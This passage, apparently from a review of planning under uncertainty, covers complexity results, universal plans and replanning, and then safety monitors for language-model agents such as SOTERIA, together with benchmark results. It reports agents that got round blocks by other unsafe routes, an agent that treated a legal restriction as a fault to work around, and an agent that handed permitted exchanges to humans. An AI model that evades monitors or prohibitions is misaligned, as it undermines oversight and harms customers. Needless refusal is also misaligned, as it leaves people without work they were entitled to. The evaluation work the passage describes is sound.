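| Push the rock off the ledge, look where it landed, and pick it up there | The rock falls to the left or to the right | Strong, if picking it up from the seabed always works |

A weak solution guarantees only that the plan can reach the goal if its actions have the right outcomes. FF-Replan starts executing such a plan with no guarantee that those outcomes will occur. A strong cyclic policy, by contrast, can never enter a dead end.

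Like a vehicle waiting in a safe state, it relies on fairness only to finish. If the rock is too heavy for the arm, every attempt fails and the vehicle keeps trying, but the attempts do no damage in this model.

The same definitions cover outside events if the planner treats whatever the ships do after an action as part of that action's outcome. One move by the vehicle among ten ships then has up to 1,024 outcomes.

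### How hard the problems are in the worst case

Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with n, the length of the problem's description. Write p(n) for some polynomial, such as n² or n³. The classes that matter here are:

- PSPACE: an algorithm needs memory of at most p(n).
- EXP: it needs time of at most 2^p(n).
- EXPSPACE: it needs memory of at most 2^p(n).
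- 2-EXP: it needs time of at most 2^(2^p(n)).
- 2-EXPSPACE: it needs memory of at most 2^(2^p(n)).

Each class contains the ones listed before it. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) establishes the complexity of classical planning. Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) proves the result for partial observation and also gives the results for full observation and no observation. The two results on robust plans come from Chrpa and Karpas.

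| Problem | Complexity | Where the difficulty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | The planner can keep one state in memory at a time, but the plan may be exponentially long |
| Several outcomes per action, and the agent sees the whole state | EXP-complete | The plan needs a branch for each outcome |
| Several possible states, and the agent sees nothing | EXPSPACE-complete | One sequence of actions has to work for a whole set of states |
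| Several possible states, and the agent sees part of the state | 2-EXP-complete | The plan needs branches, and each has to work for a set of states |
| Checking whether a plan is robust | PSPACE-complete | Looking for a disruptive sequence of events is a classical planning problem |
| Finding a robust plan | In 2-EXPSPACE (an upper bound only) | Known bounds allow a doubly exponential number of actions |

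Planning with limited observation takes so much computation because the planner must reason about sets of states. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ states but 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states. Ten variables give 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ sets.

A sequence of actions is easier to read than a policy, but it can be harder to find. If the agent can see the state, the planner can choose an action for each state separately, but otherwise the same action has to suit every state the agent might be in. Allowing a few branches doesn't remove the difficulty, because deciding whether a plan with at most k branches exists is EXPSPACE-complete even with full observation.

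Checking whether a plan is robust can be hard even if the plan contains no actions. To prove this, Chrpa and Karpas take any classical planning problem and turn all its actions into events. They then add an event that spoils the new goal and can happen only when the original goal holds. The empty plan is robust exactly when the original problem has no solution, so a fast way to check empty plans would also be a fast way to decide whether a classical planning problem has a solution.

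The bound for finding a robust plan is probably too high, and Chrpa and Karpas expect to lower it. Their proof uses the whole plan at once, and the plan may be doubly exponential in length. A search could instead store only the current set of possible states, updating it after each chosen action and discarding the earlier steps. The set takes one bit for each possible state, so the search needs only exponential memory. Rintanen describes the same kind of argument for planning without observation, and it seems to put the problem of finding robust plans in EXPSPACE as well.

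For an agent that can't observe anything, finding a plan that succeeds at least 95% of the time is harder than finding one that always succeeds. Rintanen reports that no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists that meets the 95% threshold, or any other fixed threshold between 0 and 1. A longer plan may always do a little better, and there is no general limit on how long it might have to be. If success has to be certain, the exact probabilities don't matter and the problem becomes decidable. If the agent can see the state, the problem is EXP-complete whether or not success has to be certain.

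The complexity class also depends on how problem size is measured. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016) puts planning without observation in PSPACE instead of EXPSPACE because it measures size by an explicit list of states, which may be exponentially longer than the list of variables.

All these results concern the worst case, and restricting the form of the actions may not avoid it. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) cites Bylander's result that classical planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. But real tasks often have a structure that a planner can exploit, so measured planning times are also needed.

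### Checking took a fraction of a second, searching up to 14 minutes

Chrpa and Karpas tested their methods on a laptop processor, with limits of 900 seconds and 4 GB of memory per problem. Making an ordinary plan and checking whether it was robust always took less than 0.3 seconds. Searching for a robust plan from scratch sometimes took far longer.

| Domain | Size of the six tasks | Fastest search | Slowest search |
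|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicles | 2 vehicles, 1–2 ships, 2–6 resources, grids from 3×3 to 6×6 | 0.05 s | 862.82 s |
| Underwater vehicle that can dive | 1 vehicle, 1–3 ships, 1–3 rows of deep water | 0.04 s | 15.90 s |
| Service robots | 1–2 robots, 2 rooms, 2–4 items | 0.03 s | 57.98 s |

The slowest search, on a 6×6 grid, finished within 40 seconds of the time limit, so slightly larger tasks of this kind would probably have failed.

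The long searches seem to come mostly from the agent's own choices rather than from outside events. The method keeps one set of facts that events might have made true, so it never lists the 2ᵏ outcomes. For a plan of 30 actions, the search took 863 seconds with two vehicles and about 16 seconds with one, even though the tasks with one vehicle had up to three ships. The service robots could use either hand for each item, which gave the planner many equivalent plans to consider. The planner also used breadth-first search, which tries all the shorter plans before any longer one, without estimating which are promising. Chrpa and Karpas plan to add such estimates, so these times reflect a simple first version more than robust planning in general.

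The checking times may also make checking look faster than it generally is. Whenever a plan was robust, the planner could prove it easily because the goal of the invalidating task was clearly unreachable. Proofs for other plans may require much more search.

Because checking takes little time, it makes sense to try an ordinary plan first. In the two-vehicle domain, five of the six ordinary plans were already robust. Making and checking all six took 1.4 seconds, and the one that failed would need a further 17-second search. Searching from scratch for all six took about 1,741 seconds. In the diving domain, five of the six ordinary plans failed, so this shortcut would save little, but it would take less than two seconds.

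### The argument over universal plans

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed that a robot should have a response ready for every situation. It would repeatedly classify its situation and carry out the matching response, so it would always have a next step, even after a surprise. This literature now calls such a "universal plan" a policy.

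In 1989, Matthew Ginsberg replied in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* that such plans grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, and that an agent does better if it can think further when it meets a problem. For example, a robot with 20 yes-or-no sensor readings can be in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. If it chooses between two actions in each, there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies. There are only 2ᵇ programs of b bits, so almost all of these policies need a program of about a million bits, which is no shorter than a table listing the action for every situation.

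David Chapman answered Ginsberg in the same year, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. His program Blockhead solved a block-stacking problem of the kind Ginsberg had used to argue against universal plans. It used a small network of fixed responses and a simulated visual system that picked out the relevant blocks.

Ginsberg's count is correct for a policy chosen at random, but useful policies are far from random. If only two of ten ships can reach the vehicle's route, the policy can ignore the other eight and needs 4 entries instead of 1,024. Chapman's example shows that such reductions are possible, but not how common they are. A compact policy may also take a long time to find, so the debate about storage doesn't settle how much computation planning requires.

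*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) extends a planner called Tumato, which produces an action for every valid state. Its example is a factory robot that carries workpieces on a conveyor belt. The robot has four possible locations, and its battery, load and conveyor each have two possible conditions, which makes 32 states. Tumato took 2 to 3 seconds to plan for this example and about 75 seconds for a larger model with 2,688 states.

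That is roughly 0.03 seconds per state in the larger model. At the same rate, ten more yes-or-no variables would raise the time to about 21 hours, and twenty more to about two and a half years.

In return, the policy gives the robot an action even after an event that the model leaves out, as long as the table includes the resulting state. Suppose someone switches on the conveyor while the robot is in the corridor with a low battery, which breaks a safety rule. The policy's entry for this state is to stop the conveyor before going to the charger. But the planner can't guarantee that nothing bad happens before the robot responds.

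Requiring a safe action for every state can also leave the agent with no policy at all. In another example by Vermaelen and Holvoet, a robot on a 5×5 grid with dangerous outer cells may drift sideways as it moves. Many cells have no safe action, so no complete policy exists. Engineers have to add assumptions that rule those cells out, and the guarantee then depends on those assumptions.

### What planners for non-deterministic actions can solve

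Planners don't have to fill in the whole table, because many states never arise under a sensible policy. PRP, a planner from 2012, starts with a plan that works if all goes well, then looks for states the plan could lead to but doesn't yet cover. It repeats this until none are left. It also uses only the relevant parts of a state, so one entry can cover many states.

The planner PRP solved only one of the twelve test problems in the experiments by Chrpa and colleagues, although all twelve have solutions. This is partly because the encoding allows any set of independent events to follow any action, so a single action can have many outcomes. In many standard test problems for planners like PRP, an action has only a few.

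These results are from 2020, and planners have improved since. In *PRP Rebooted* (2024), Muise, McIlraith and Beck reported that their new planner, PR2, outperformed the leading earlier planners in nearly all of their test domains. Those domains test planners on non-deterministic actions, so the improvement may not carry over fully to problems with many outside events.

### Planning until replanning becomes unlikely

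One compromise is to prepare for the likely surprises and replan after the rest. *Incremental Plan Aggregation for Generating Policies in MDPs* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, Kuter and Infantes, 2010) describes a planner called RFF that does this. RFF won the fully observable track of the 2008 probabilistic planning competition. It works as follows:

1. It simplifies the problem as FF-Replan does and asks the classical planner FF for a plan from the starting state.
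2. It adds the plan to the policy, so that each state along the way has an action.
3. It simulates the policy many times with the real probabilities and records how often a run reaches a state with no entry.
4. If this happens more often than a chosen threshold allows, it plans from some of those states, adds the new plans to the policy and simulates again.
5. Once the chance is below the threshold, the agent sets out. If it still reaches a state with no entry, it replans.

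An example shows why this can save so much work. Suppose a mission has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a surprise. For simplicity, assume that recovering from a surprise adds no steps.

| Surprises covered | Combinations to prepare for | Chance of having to replan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65% |
| Up to one | 11 | 26% |
| Up to two | 56 | 7% |
| Up to three | 176 | 1.3% |
| All ten | 1,024 | 0% |

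With a threshold of 10%, the planner could stop after 56 of the 1,024 combinations. It might need fewer than 56 plans, since different combinations can lead to the same state.

The threshold controls how often the agent has to replan, not how often it comes to harm. A 7% chance of having to replan is acceptable if all the uncovered states are safe places to stop. If some are dead ends, the agent needs a separate limit on the chance of reaching those. The threshold also works only if the probabilities are roughly right, whereas a strong cyclic policy depends only on which outcomes are possible.

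### Pretending to choose the outcome

A planner can also save work by treating each action as if the agent could choose its outcome. Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft did this at the software company SAP to generate business processes automatically. They didn't have to write a model themselves because SAP already had one, covering 404 kinds of business object, such as a customer quote, and 2,418 actions on them. About 200 people had worked on it part-time over more than five years.

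In their example, an employee has to create a follow-up document for a quote and then archive the quote. The software first checks whether the quote is complete and consistent, and either check can fail. A strong cyclic plan would repeat a failed check until it passed, but the data in the quote doesn't change while the process runs, so the check would fail every time.

A strong plan is also usually impossible, because nothing in the model can repair an incomplete quote. The planner found strong plans for only 10.38% of 548,987 test tasks. More computing power would have helped little. In a second experiment with a wider search, the planner proved that 74.1% of the tasks had no strong plan and left only 15.54% undecided.

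Hoffmann and colleagues therefore defined a weaker standard. At least one outcome of each action must lead to the goal, and the plan may leave another outcome unhandled only if the goal is unreachable from it. This is still stricter than the standard for an ordinary weak plan, which may ignore outcomes it could have handled. If a quote might need a manager's approval, for instance, the plan must include the steps for getting that approval. The planner found such plans for 80.48% of the tasks and marked the unhandled outcomes so that a person could decide what to do about them.

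The SAP planner treats outcomes as choices only when estimating how far away the goal is. Its search still creates a branch for every outcome and has to handle each one, whereas FF-Replan acts on the optimistic plan itself. An overly optimistic estimate can therefore send the SAP planner's search in a poor direction, but it can't by itself cause the search to omit an outcome.

The optimistic estimate is also good at detecting dead ends. If the goal is unreachable even when the agent can choose every outcome, it is also unreachable when the agent can't. This test confirmed every dead end in all 441,884 plans the planner found. All but six of the plans took less than half a second to find, although a single business object can have up to 12 million states. Without such estimates, the planner made little progress.

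The results depend on a setting where failures are unusually easy to handle, because if a check fails, the quote is held for an employee. But a vehicle with no plan for the outcome "a ship is above me" may have nobody to take over.

### What an agent pays if it plans less in advance

An agent that plans as it goes avoids most of this work but has to spend time planning during the mission. On one vehicle problem with a 16×16 grid, the agent that replanned after every event spent about 40 seconds planning over roughly 100 actions, or about 0.4 seconds per action. That is acceptable if the ships are far away, but the average doesn't show the longest delay in a dangerous place, which matters most.

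Caution can also require extra actions. In a Perestroika problem on a 9×9 grid, the method that estimates danger and runs for the nearest safe state always succeeded but took about 119 actions, while the method that moves between safe states with short robust plans took about 56. For a language-model agent under SOTERIA, each rejected plan or blocked call can require another call to the model.

An agent that plans during execution also repeats work, because it solves the same problem on every mission unless it stores the answer. On the one vehicle problem that PRP solved, the safe-state method planned for an average of 0.41 seconds per mission, compared with 987 seconds for PRP's complete policy. If every mission began in the same way, the policy would start to save planning time after about 2,400 missions. A vehicle that makes one trip a week would need 46 years to complete that many, whereas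 a fleet of a thousand vehicles, each making one trip a day, would need three days. If the shipping routes changed in the meantime, the planner would have to compute the policy again.

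## Can the agent still finish its task safely?

An agent that leaves some outcomes out of its plan saves computation, but one of those outcomes may occur when its task is half done. The agent then has no planned next step, and stopping there may cause harm. An agent faces much the same problem when its monitor blocks an action.

In a constructed example, an airline assistant has to move a customer to another flight. It cancels the old reservation, which the rules allow, and then tries to pay for the new one with a card that isn't in the customer's profile. The rules forbid this, so the monitor blocks the booking. If somebody else has taken the old seat in the meantime, the agent can't restore the old reservation or finish the task, and the customer has no flight, even though the monitor worked correctly.

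### Counting only tasks that end well

A tally of blocked actions would count this run in the monitor's favour. Dantas and colleagues use a stricter measure, the safe success rate (SSR). For a set of tasks T and a safety property φ, with πₜ for the agent's plan in task t,

SSR = |{t ∈ T : the agent completes t correctly and πₜ ⊨ φ}| / |T|

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 70 but breaks a rule in 20 of them, and it fails the other 30 without breaking any rules. It has completed 70% of its tasks and followed the rules in 80%, but its safe success rate is only 50%.

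The rate does not distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent that hands its 50 failed tasks to an employee scores the same as one that deletes a customer's records in each of its 50, so a fair comparison also needs the number of violations.

### The verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out transactions for simulated customers. Safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey calls this loss the "verifier tax" and explains that blocked agents found other unsafe ways to proceed.

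The 6% of unsafe actions that got through can't easily explain such a low figure. If each unsafe attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an agent would need to make about 48 attempts in a task before its chance of a clean run fell to 5%, since 0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05. The agents probably also left many tasks unfinished or got them wrong. How much the safeguards reduced safe completion also depends on how many tasks the same agents would have completed safely without them. If that was 8%, the safeguards made little difference, but if it was 40%, they made the agents nearly useless.

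Dantas and colleagues consider this the most consequential finding in their review, but they warn that it needs independent replication because it rests on one study, which they rate at moderate risk of bias. Most of the review's main claims receive the lowest certainty rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. It's reasonable to believe that blocking can keep agents from finishing tasks, but there is much less reason to expect the same 5% figure elsewhere.

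### What SOTERIA completed, and at what price

More evidence comes from tests by He and colleagues of SOTERIA, which verifies a language model's plan and then monitors each tool call. Four language models attempted each of 207 tasks once. The set included 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-Bench, and 43 longer tasks with files and documents from a benchmark called Toolathlon.

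He and colleagues compared SOTERIA with an agent that had no safeguards and with three monitors: AgentSpec; NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge each action; and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks the agent against a set of formal conditions. The "safely" columns in the table give safe success rates, meaning how often the agent completed the task without breaking any of the formal rules. SOTERIA's agents broke none of these rules in any run.

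| Tasks | Model | Completed, no safeguards | Completed safely, no safeguards | Completed safely, best of three monitors | Completed safely, SOTERIA | Cost per task, no safeguards | Cost per task, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.031 | $0.125 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | $0.020 | $0.134 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 70.0% | $0.076 | $0.132 |
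| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 | $0.796 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% | $0.036 | $0.154 |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% | $0.031 | $0.132 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% | $0.074 | $0.195 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.370 | $0.640 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 | $0.033 |
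| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 16.3% | $0.212 | $0.037 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 9.3% | $0.341 | $0.083 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.972 | $0.431 |

The three monitors on their own show something like a verifier tax. In the retail tasks, adding one of them lowered the safe success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of monitor and model. In the airline tasks, it raised the rate in seven combinations and lowered it in five. The evidence is modest because the differences were often only a few points, each model's three comparisons use the same baseline run without safeguards, and He and colleagues set up the rival systems themselves. It suggests a much smaller tax than the τ-Bench study does.

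SOTERIA avoided the tax partly because its plan gives the agent a next step. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 was often too cautious in the retail tasks. In one, a customer wanted to exchange an item, and the agent looked up the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the request to a human employee instead of making the exchange. Such a transfer is safe, but the agent still fails the task. The agent made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it used SOTERIA. Much of the rise from 46.5% to 90.4% therefore seems to come from work that the agent would otherwise have handed over.

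The Toolathlon results are less favourable. Without safeguards, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without violations. With SOTERIA it completed eight, all without violations. Haiku completed seven tasks without safeguards, two of them without violations, and four with SOTERIA, all without violations. GPT-5.4-mini completed five with or without SOTERIA, and Gemini completed one more with it.

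Whether Opus made a good trade depends on what the rules protect. Many Toolathlon rules are about procedure, such as listing the folder before writing a file and reading the file afterwards. In one task, Gemini without safeguards broke three rules with two calls, one to look up experiment results and one to write them to a file. This did the user no harm if the file was correct and replaced nothing. But the agent hadn't checked whether a file with that name already existed, so it could have overwritten something the user needed.

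SOTERIA cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an agent without safeguards in the airline and retail tasks, because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. It was cheaper than that agent in the Toolathlon tasks with every model, because each task needs only one plan and the plan helps avoid wasted steps.

Dividing the cost by the safe success rate gives the price of one safely completed task. For Opus, SOTERIA raised this price from $0.61 to $0.90 in the airline tasks, but lowered it from $0.80 to $0.71 in the retail tasks and from $8.38 to $2.32 in Toolathlon. These prices exclude the cost of any harm and the few hours people spent on the rules for each benchmark.

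### Which part removed the violations

He and colleagues also tested SOTERIA on the airline tasks by adding its parts one at a time. "Sub-plans" in the table are verified plans for standard procedures, such as a cancellation. The language model can combine them into a larger plan.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: completed safely | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed safely |
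|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone prevented only three violations with each model. The agent was free to depart from its plan, and the planner sometimes ran out of attempts before it had a fully verified one, so this result doesn't mean that the proofs were wrong. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, the planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 turns with sub-plans and in 38 of 60 without them. The table doesn't include SOTERIA's strict mode, which holds the agent to a verified plan, so it doesn't show what verification can do when the agent has to follow its plan.

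The monitor removed every remaining violation without reducing the number of completed tasks. With Gemini, the agent completed 62% of tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor. Without the monitor, it broke rules in more than a third of the tasks it completed. Blocked agents evidently found a way to continue without breaking the rules.

It's unclear how much they needed the plan for that, because no version in the table has the monitor without a plan. AgentSpec is the nearest substitute, but it isn't an equivalent monitor. Even with He et al.'s rules translated into its format, its agents committed 8 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 14 with Gemini.

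In five further runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, He and colleagues allowed the planner three retries instead of eight to save money. SOTERIA then completed an average of 50.8% of tasks safely and AgentSpec 48.0%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so it is not clear that SOTERIA completes more tasks with this retry limit. SOTERIA was still clearly safer, with no violations compared with an average of 4.4 per run for AgentSpec.

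The perfect safety score also needs careful interpretation, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces. If a rule requires one call to come before another, a working monitor blocks every call that would break it, so zero violations mainly confirms that the software works. The result is more informative for rules about what must happen afterwards, such as reading a file back, because blocking calls isn't enough to enforce them.

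He and colleagues corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. That was sensible, but an airline writing its own rules would not start with an already improved set. Its agent could score 100% while following a mistaken rule. A stronger test would ask people who hadn't seen the rules to judge whether each run did any harm.

### Tests in which the world changes

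Almost nothing in these 207 tasks changes unless the agent acts, which suits SOTERIA's formal model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes τ²-bench in the same way, and *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) classifies both τ²-bench and Toolathlon as static. SOTERIA's agents often had to recover from their own mistakes, but they did not have to handle, for example, a flight departing while they waited for a customer to reply.

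Both papers introduce benchmarks in which outside events occur during the task. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third benchmark, in which a main agent delegates work to subagents and receives their results while doing something else. The subagents belong to the same system, but the main agent doesn't control when their results arrive or what they contain.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best result in the paper | What the scores measure |
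|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | 1,120 | 42.1% (GPT-5) | Success only |
| STT-Arena | 227 | 35.39% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Success only, including correct reports that a task is impossible |
| Async-RBench | 200 | 38.8% of tasks (GPT-5.6 Terra) | Success, and separately the response to each event, which includes prohibited changes |

### Running out of time in Gaia2

Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Its clock keeps running while the language model generates a response. In one task, the agent has to message the colleagues the user is meeting and ask who will order a cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, it must order one itself. In another, the agent has to change the calendar if a friend replies suggesting a different time for a property viewing.

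A program compares every change the agent makes with a set of correct changes that people wrote in advance. The agent fails the task if it sends an extra message or deletes the wrong thing, but also if it misses a deadline, so the score doesn't show how many failures did harm.

Thinking longer helped GPT-5 with ordinary tasks and hurt it with urgent ones.

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Tasks that need many actions in the right order | Tasks with deadlines |
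|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then ran the deadline tasks again as if the model's answers took no time. At the high setting, GPT-5's score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, so it could solve about a third of these tasks but took too long to answer. A safety check that needs more reasoning would add to the delay.

These models date from 2025. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results, in which GPT-5.5 scores 56.4% overall. That score appears to average five categories, whereas the original 42.1% covers seven. GPT-5 averages 48.2% over the same five, so the improvement is about 8 points. On tasks that require the agent to adapt to a change, GPT-5.5 scores 55.0%, compared with 40.4% for GPT-5. But on tasks with deadlines it scores only 4.4%, slightly less than the 5.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.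 Stronger models have since appeared, so even these figures may understate what agents can now do.

### Broken plans in STT-Arena

Each task in STT-Arena contains a trigger that can make the agent's plan fail. For example, an agent might look for the cheapest flight, but the prices might change before it buys the ticket. To confirm that the triggers matter, Hui and colleagues had one program write a plan for a world without the trigger and another carry out that plan in a world with it. They kept only the tasks in which the plan failed.

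Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.39%. The best score stayed below 50% even when models had eight attempts and needed only one success. An agent that acts on a real bank account or booking system usually can't discard seven failed attempts, so the single-attempt score is more relevant to safety.

Hui and colleagues also removed the triggers and tested four of the models again. All four did better, but their ranking changed, so a high score without outside events is a poor guide to which model copes best with them.

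By comparing successful and failed runs, Hui and colleagues found three common mistakes:

- The agent continues with its old plan after the world has changed. In one run, it kept trying a route that had become blocked. PLANEX, the 1972 robot program, could get stuck in the same way at a jammed door.
- The agent notices a failure but misunderstands the cause. In one run, it treated a legal restriction as a technical fault and tried to work around it.
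- The agent adjusts its plan but doesn't check the result. In one run, it successfully moved some resources and stopped, although they covered only part of what was needed.

The second mistake is the most worrying for safety, because an agent that treats a prohibition as a malfunction may try to get around it. STT-Arena doesn't measure how often this leads to harm. For tasks that can be completed, it checks only the final state, so it can miss damage along the way.

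Some tasks in STT-Arena become impossible, and the agent succeeds only if it recognises this and tells the user. This is the closest STT-Arena comes to rewarding a safe stop. Models can learn to do this. Hui and colleagues trained the small model Qwen-3-4B on successful runs from which they had removed blind retries and other poor steps. Its score on the impossible tasks rose from 10% to about 61%, but its overall score reached only about 25%, because it learned to report impossible tasks much better than it learned to recover when a task was still possible.

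### Late and repeated news in Async-RBench

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, one subagent reports that a program has passed its tests, and another then changes the code. The report was true when the subagent wrote it, but it no longer applies to the current program. The main agent gets no message about this, so it has to work out that it needs to run the tests again.

Zeng and colleagues score the response to each event on four points: whether the agent made the required changes, kept valid work, avoided prohibited changes and ran the necessary checks. P is the average of the points that apply, and Q, also between 0 and 1, measures whether the outcome is right. For one event, the Dynamic Replanning Score is

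DRS = 100 × (P + Q) / 2

The nine agents' average scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1. Programs that Zeng and colleagues wrote to give the correct response scored between 96.4 and 98.8, so the tasks were reasonable. The agents did worst when a subagent repeated an earlier report (8.6 on average) and when a subagent failed (12.2). These averages are low partly because an agent that finished before the report arrived scored zero. But repeated reports are still a hazard, since an agent that treats an old request as new may make the same payment twice.

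Of the three benchmarks, only Async-RBench explicitly gives credit for avoiding prohibited changes, but its score, the DRS, combines this credit with credit for everything else it measures. Suppose an agent sends a customer the same notice twice, which the task prohibits, but does everything else correctly. P is then 3/4 and Q is 1, so the agent scores 87.5, far above any agent's average. The DRS therefore doesn't show how often agents make prohibited changes, which a safety engineer would want to know.

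The nine agents completed an average of 26.0% of tasks when results arrived one at a time and 29.7% when all the results arrived together at the end. Some of this difference may be chance, because the subagents worked separately in the two conditions, but every agent completed fewer tasks when results arrived one at a time. Waiting for all the results may be an easy precaution when the delay does no harm.

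### Repairing only what the event changed

Zeng and colleagues told three of their agents to rebuild the rest of the plan whenever a result arrived. The agents' scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they made 7.5% to 10.2% more calls to the language model. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the agents may not have followed the instruction, or their new plans may have repeated the old mistakes.

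A narrower repair worked much better in a different setting. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), language models translated robot tasks into scheduling problems, which a separate program called CP-SAT solved. The schedules were correct in 98.8% of cases when the task stayed the same, but in 46.1% when events changed the goals or constraints during execution. This rose to 84.5% when the system kept its existing description of the task and updated only the constraints that the event had affected.

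The robots had an easier problem in one respect, because the system received a description of each event in words and didn't have to discover it. The scoring was also strict, since it counted a safe plan as a failure if it was slower than the best possible schedule. Still, the results suggest that an agent recovers better if it has an explicit model and can tell which parts of it are out of date.

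### Adding outside events to a safety test

SOTERIA's tests measure rule-breaking, but they don't include the outside changes that Gaia2 and STT-Arena use when measuring success. A safe success rate for a changing world would need both measurements, and the method in *DynaWeave* could add the missing events to SOTERIA's tests. It takes an existing task, adds an event that the agent didn't cause, and adjusts the scoring if needed. The event can occur immediately after a particular tool call, such as when another guest books a hotel room after the agent checks that it's free but before the agent can book it.

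Yang and colleagues have already applied this method to τ²-bench, though they used the results to train agents, not to test their safety. A tester could use the same method to make a flight depart just after SOTERIA's agent has confirmed that the customer hasn't flown. The scoring would also have to change, because the current rule would accept the cancellation.
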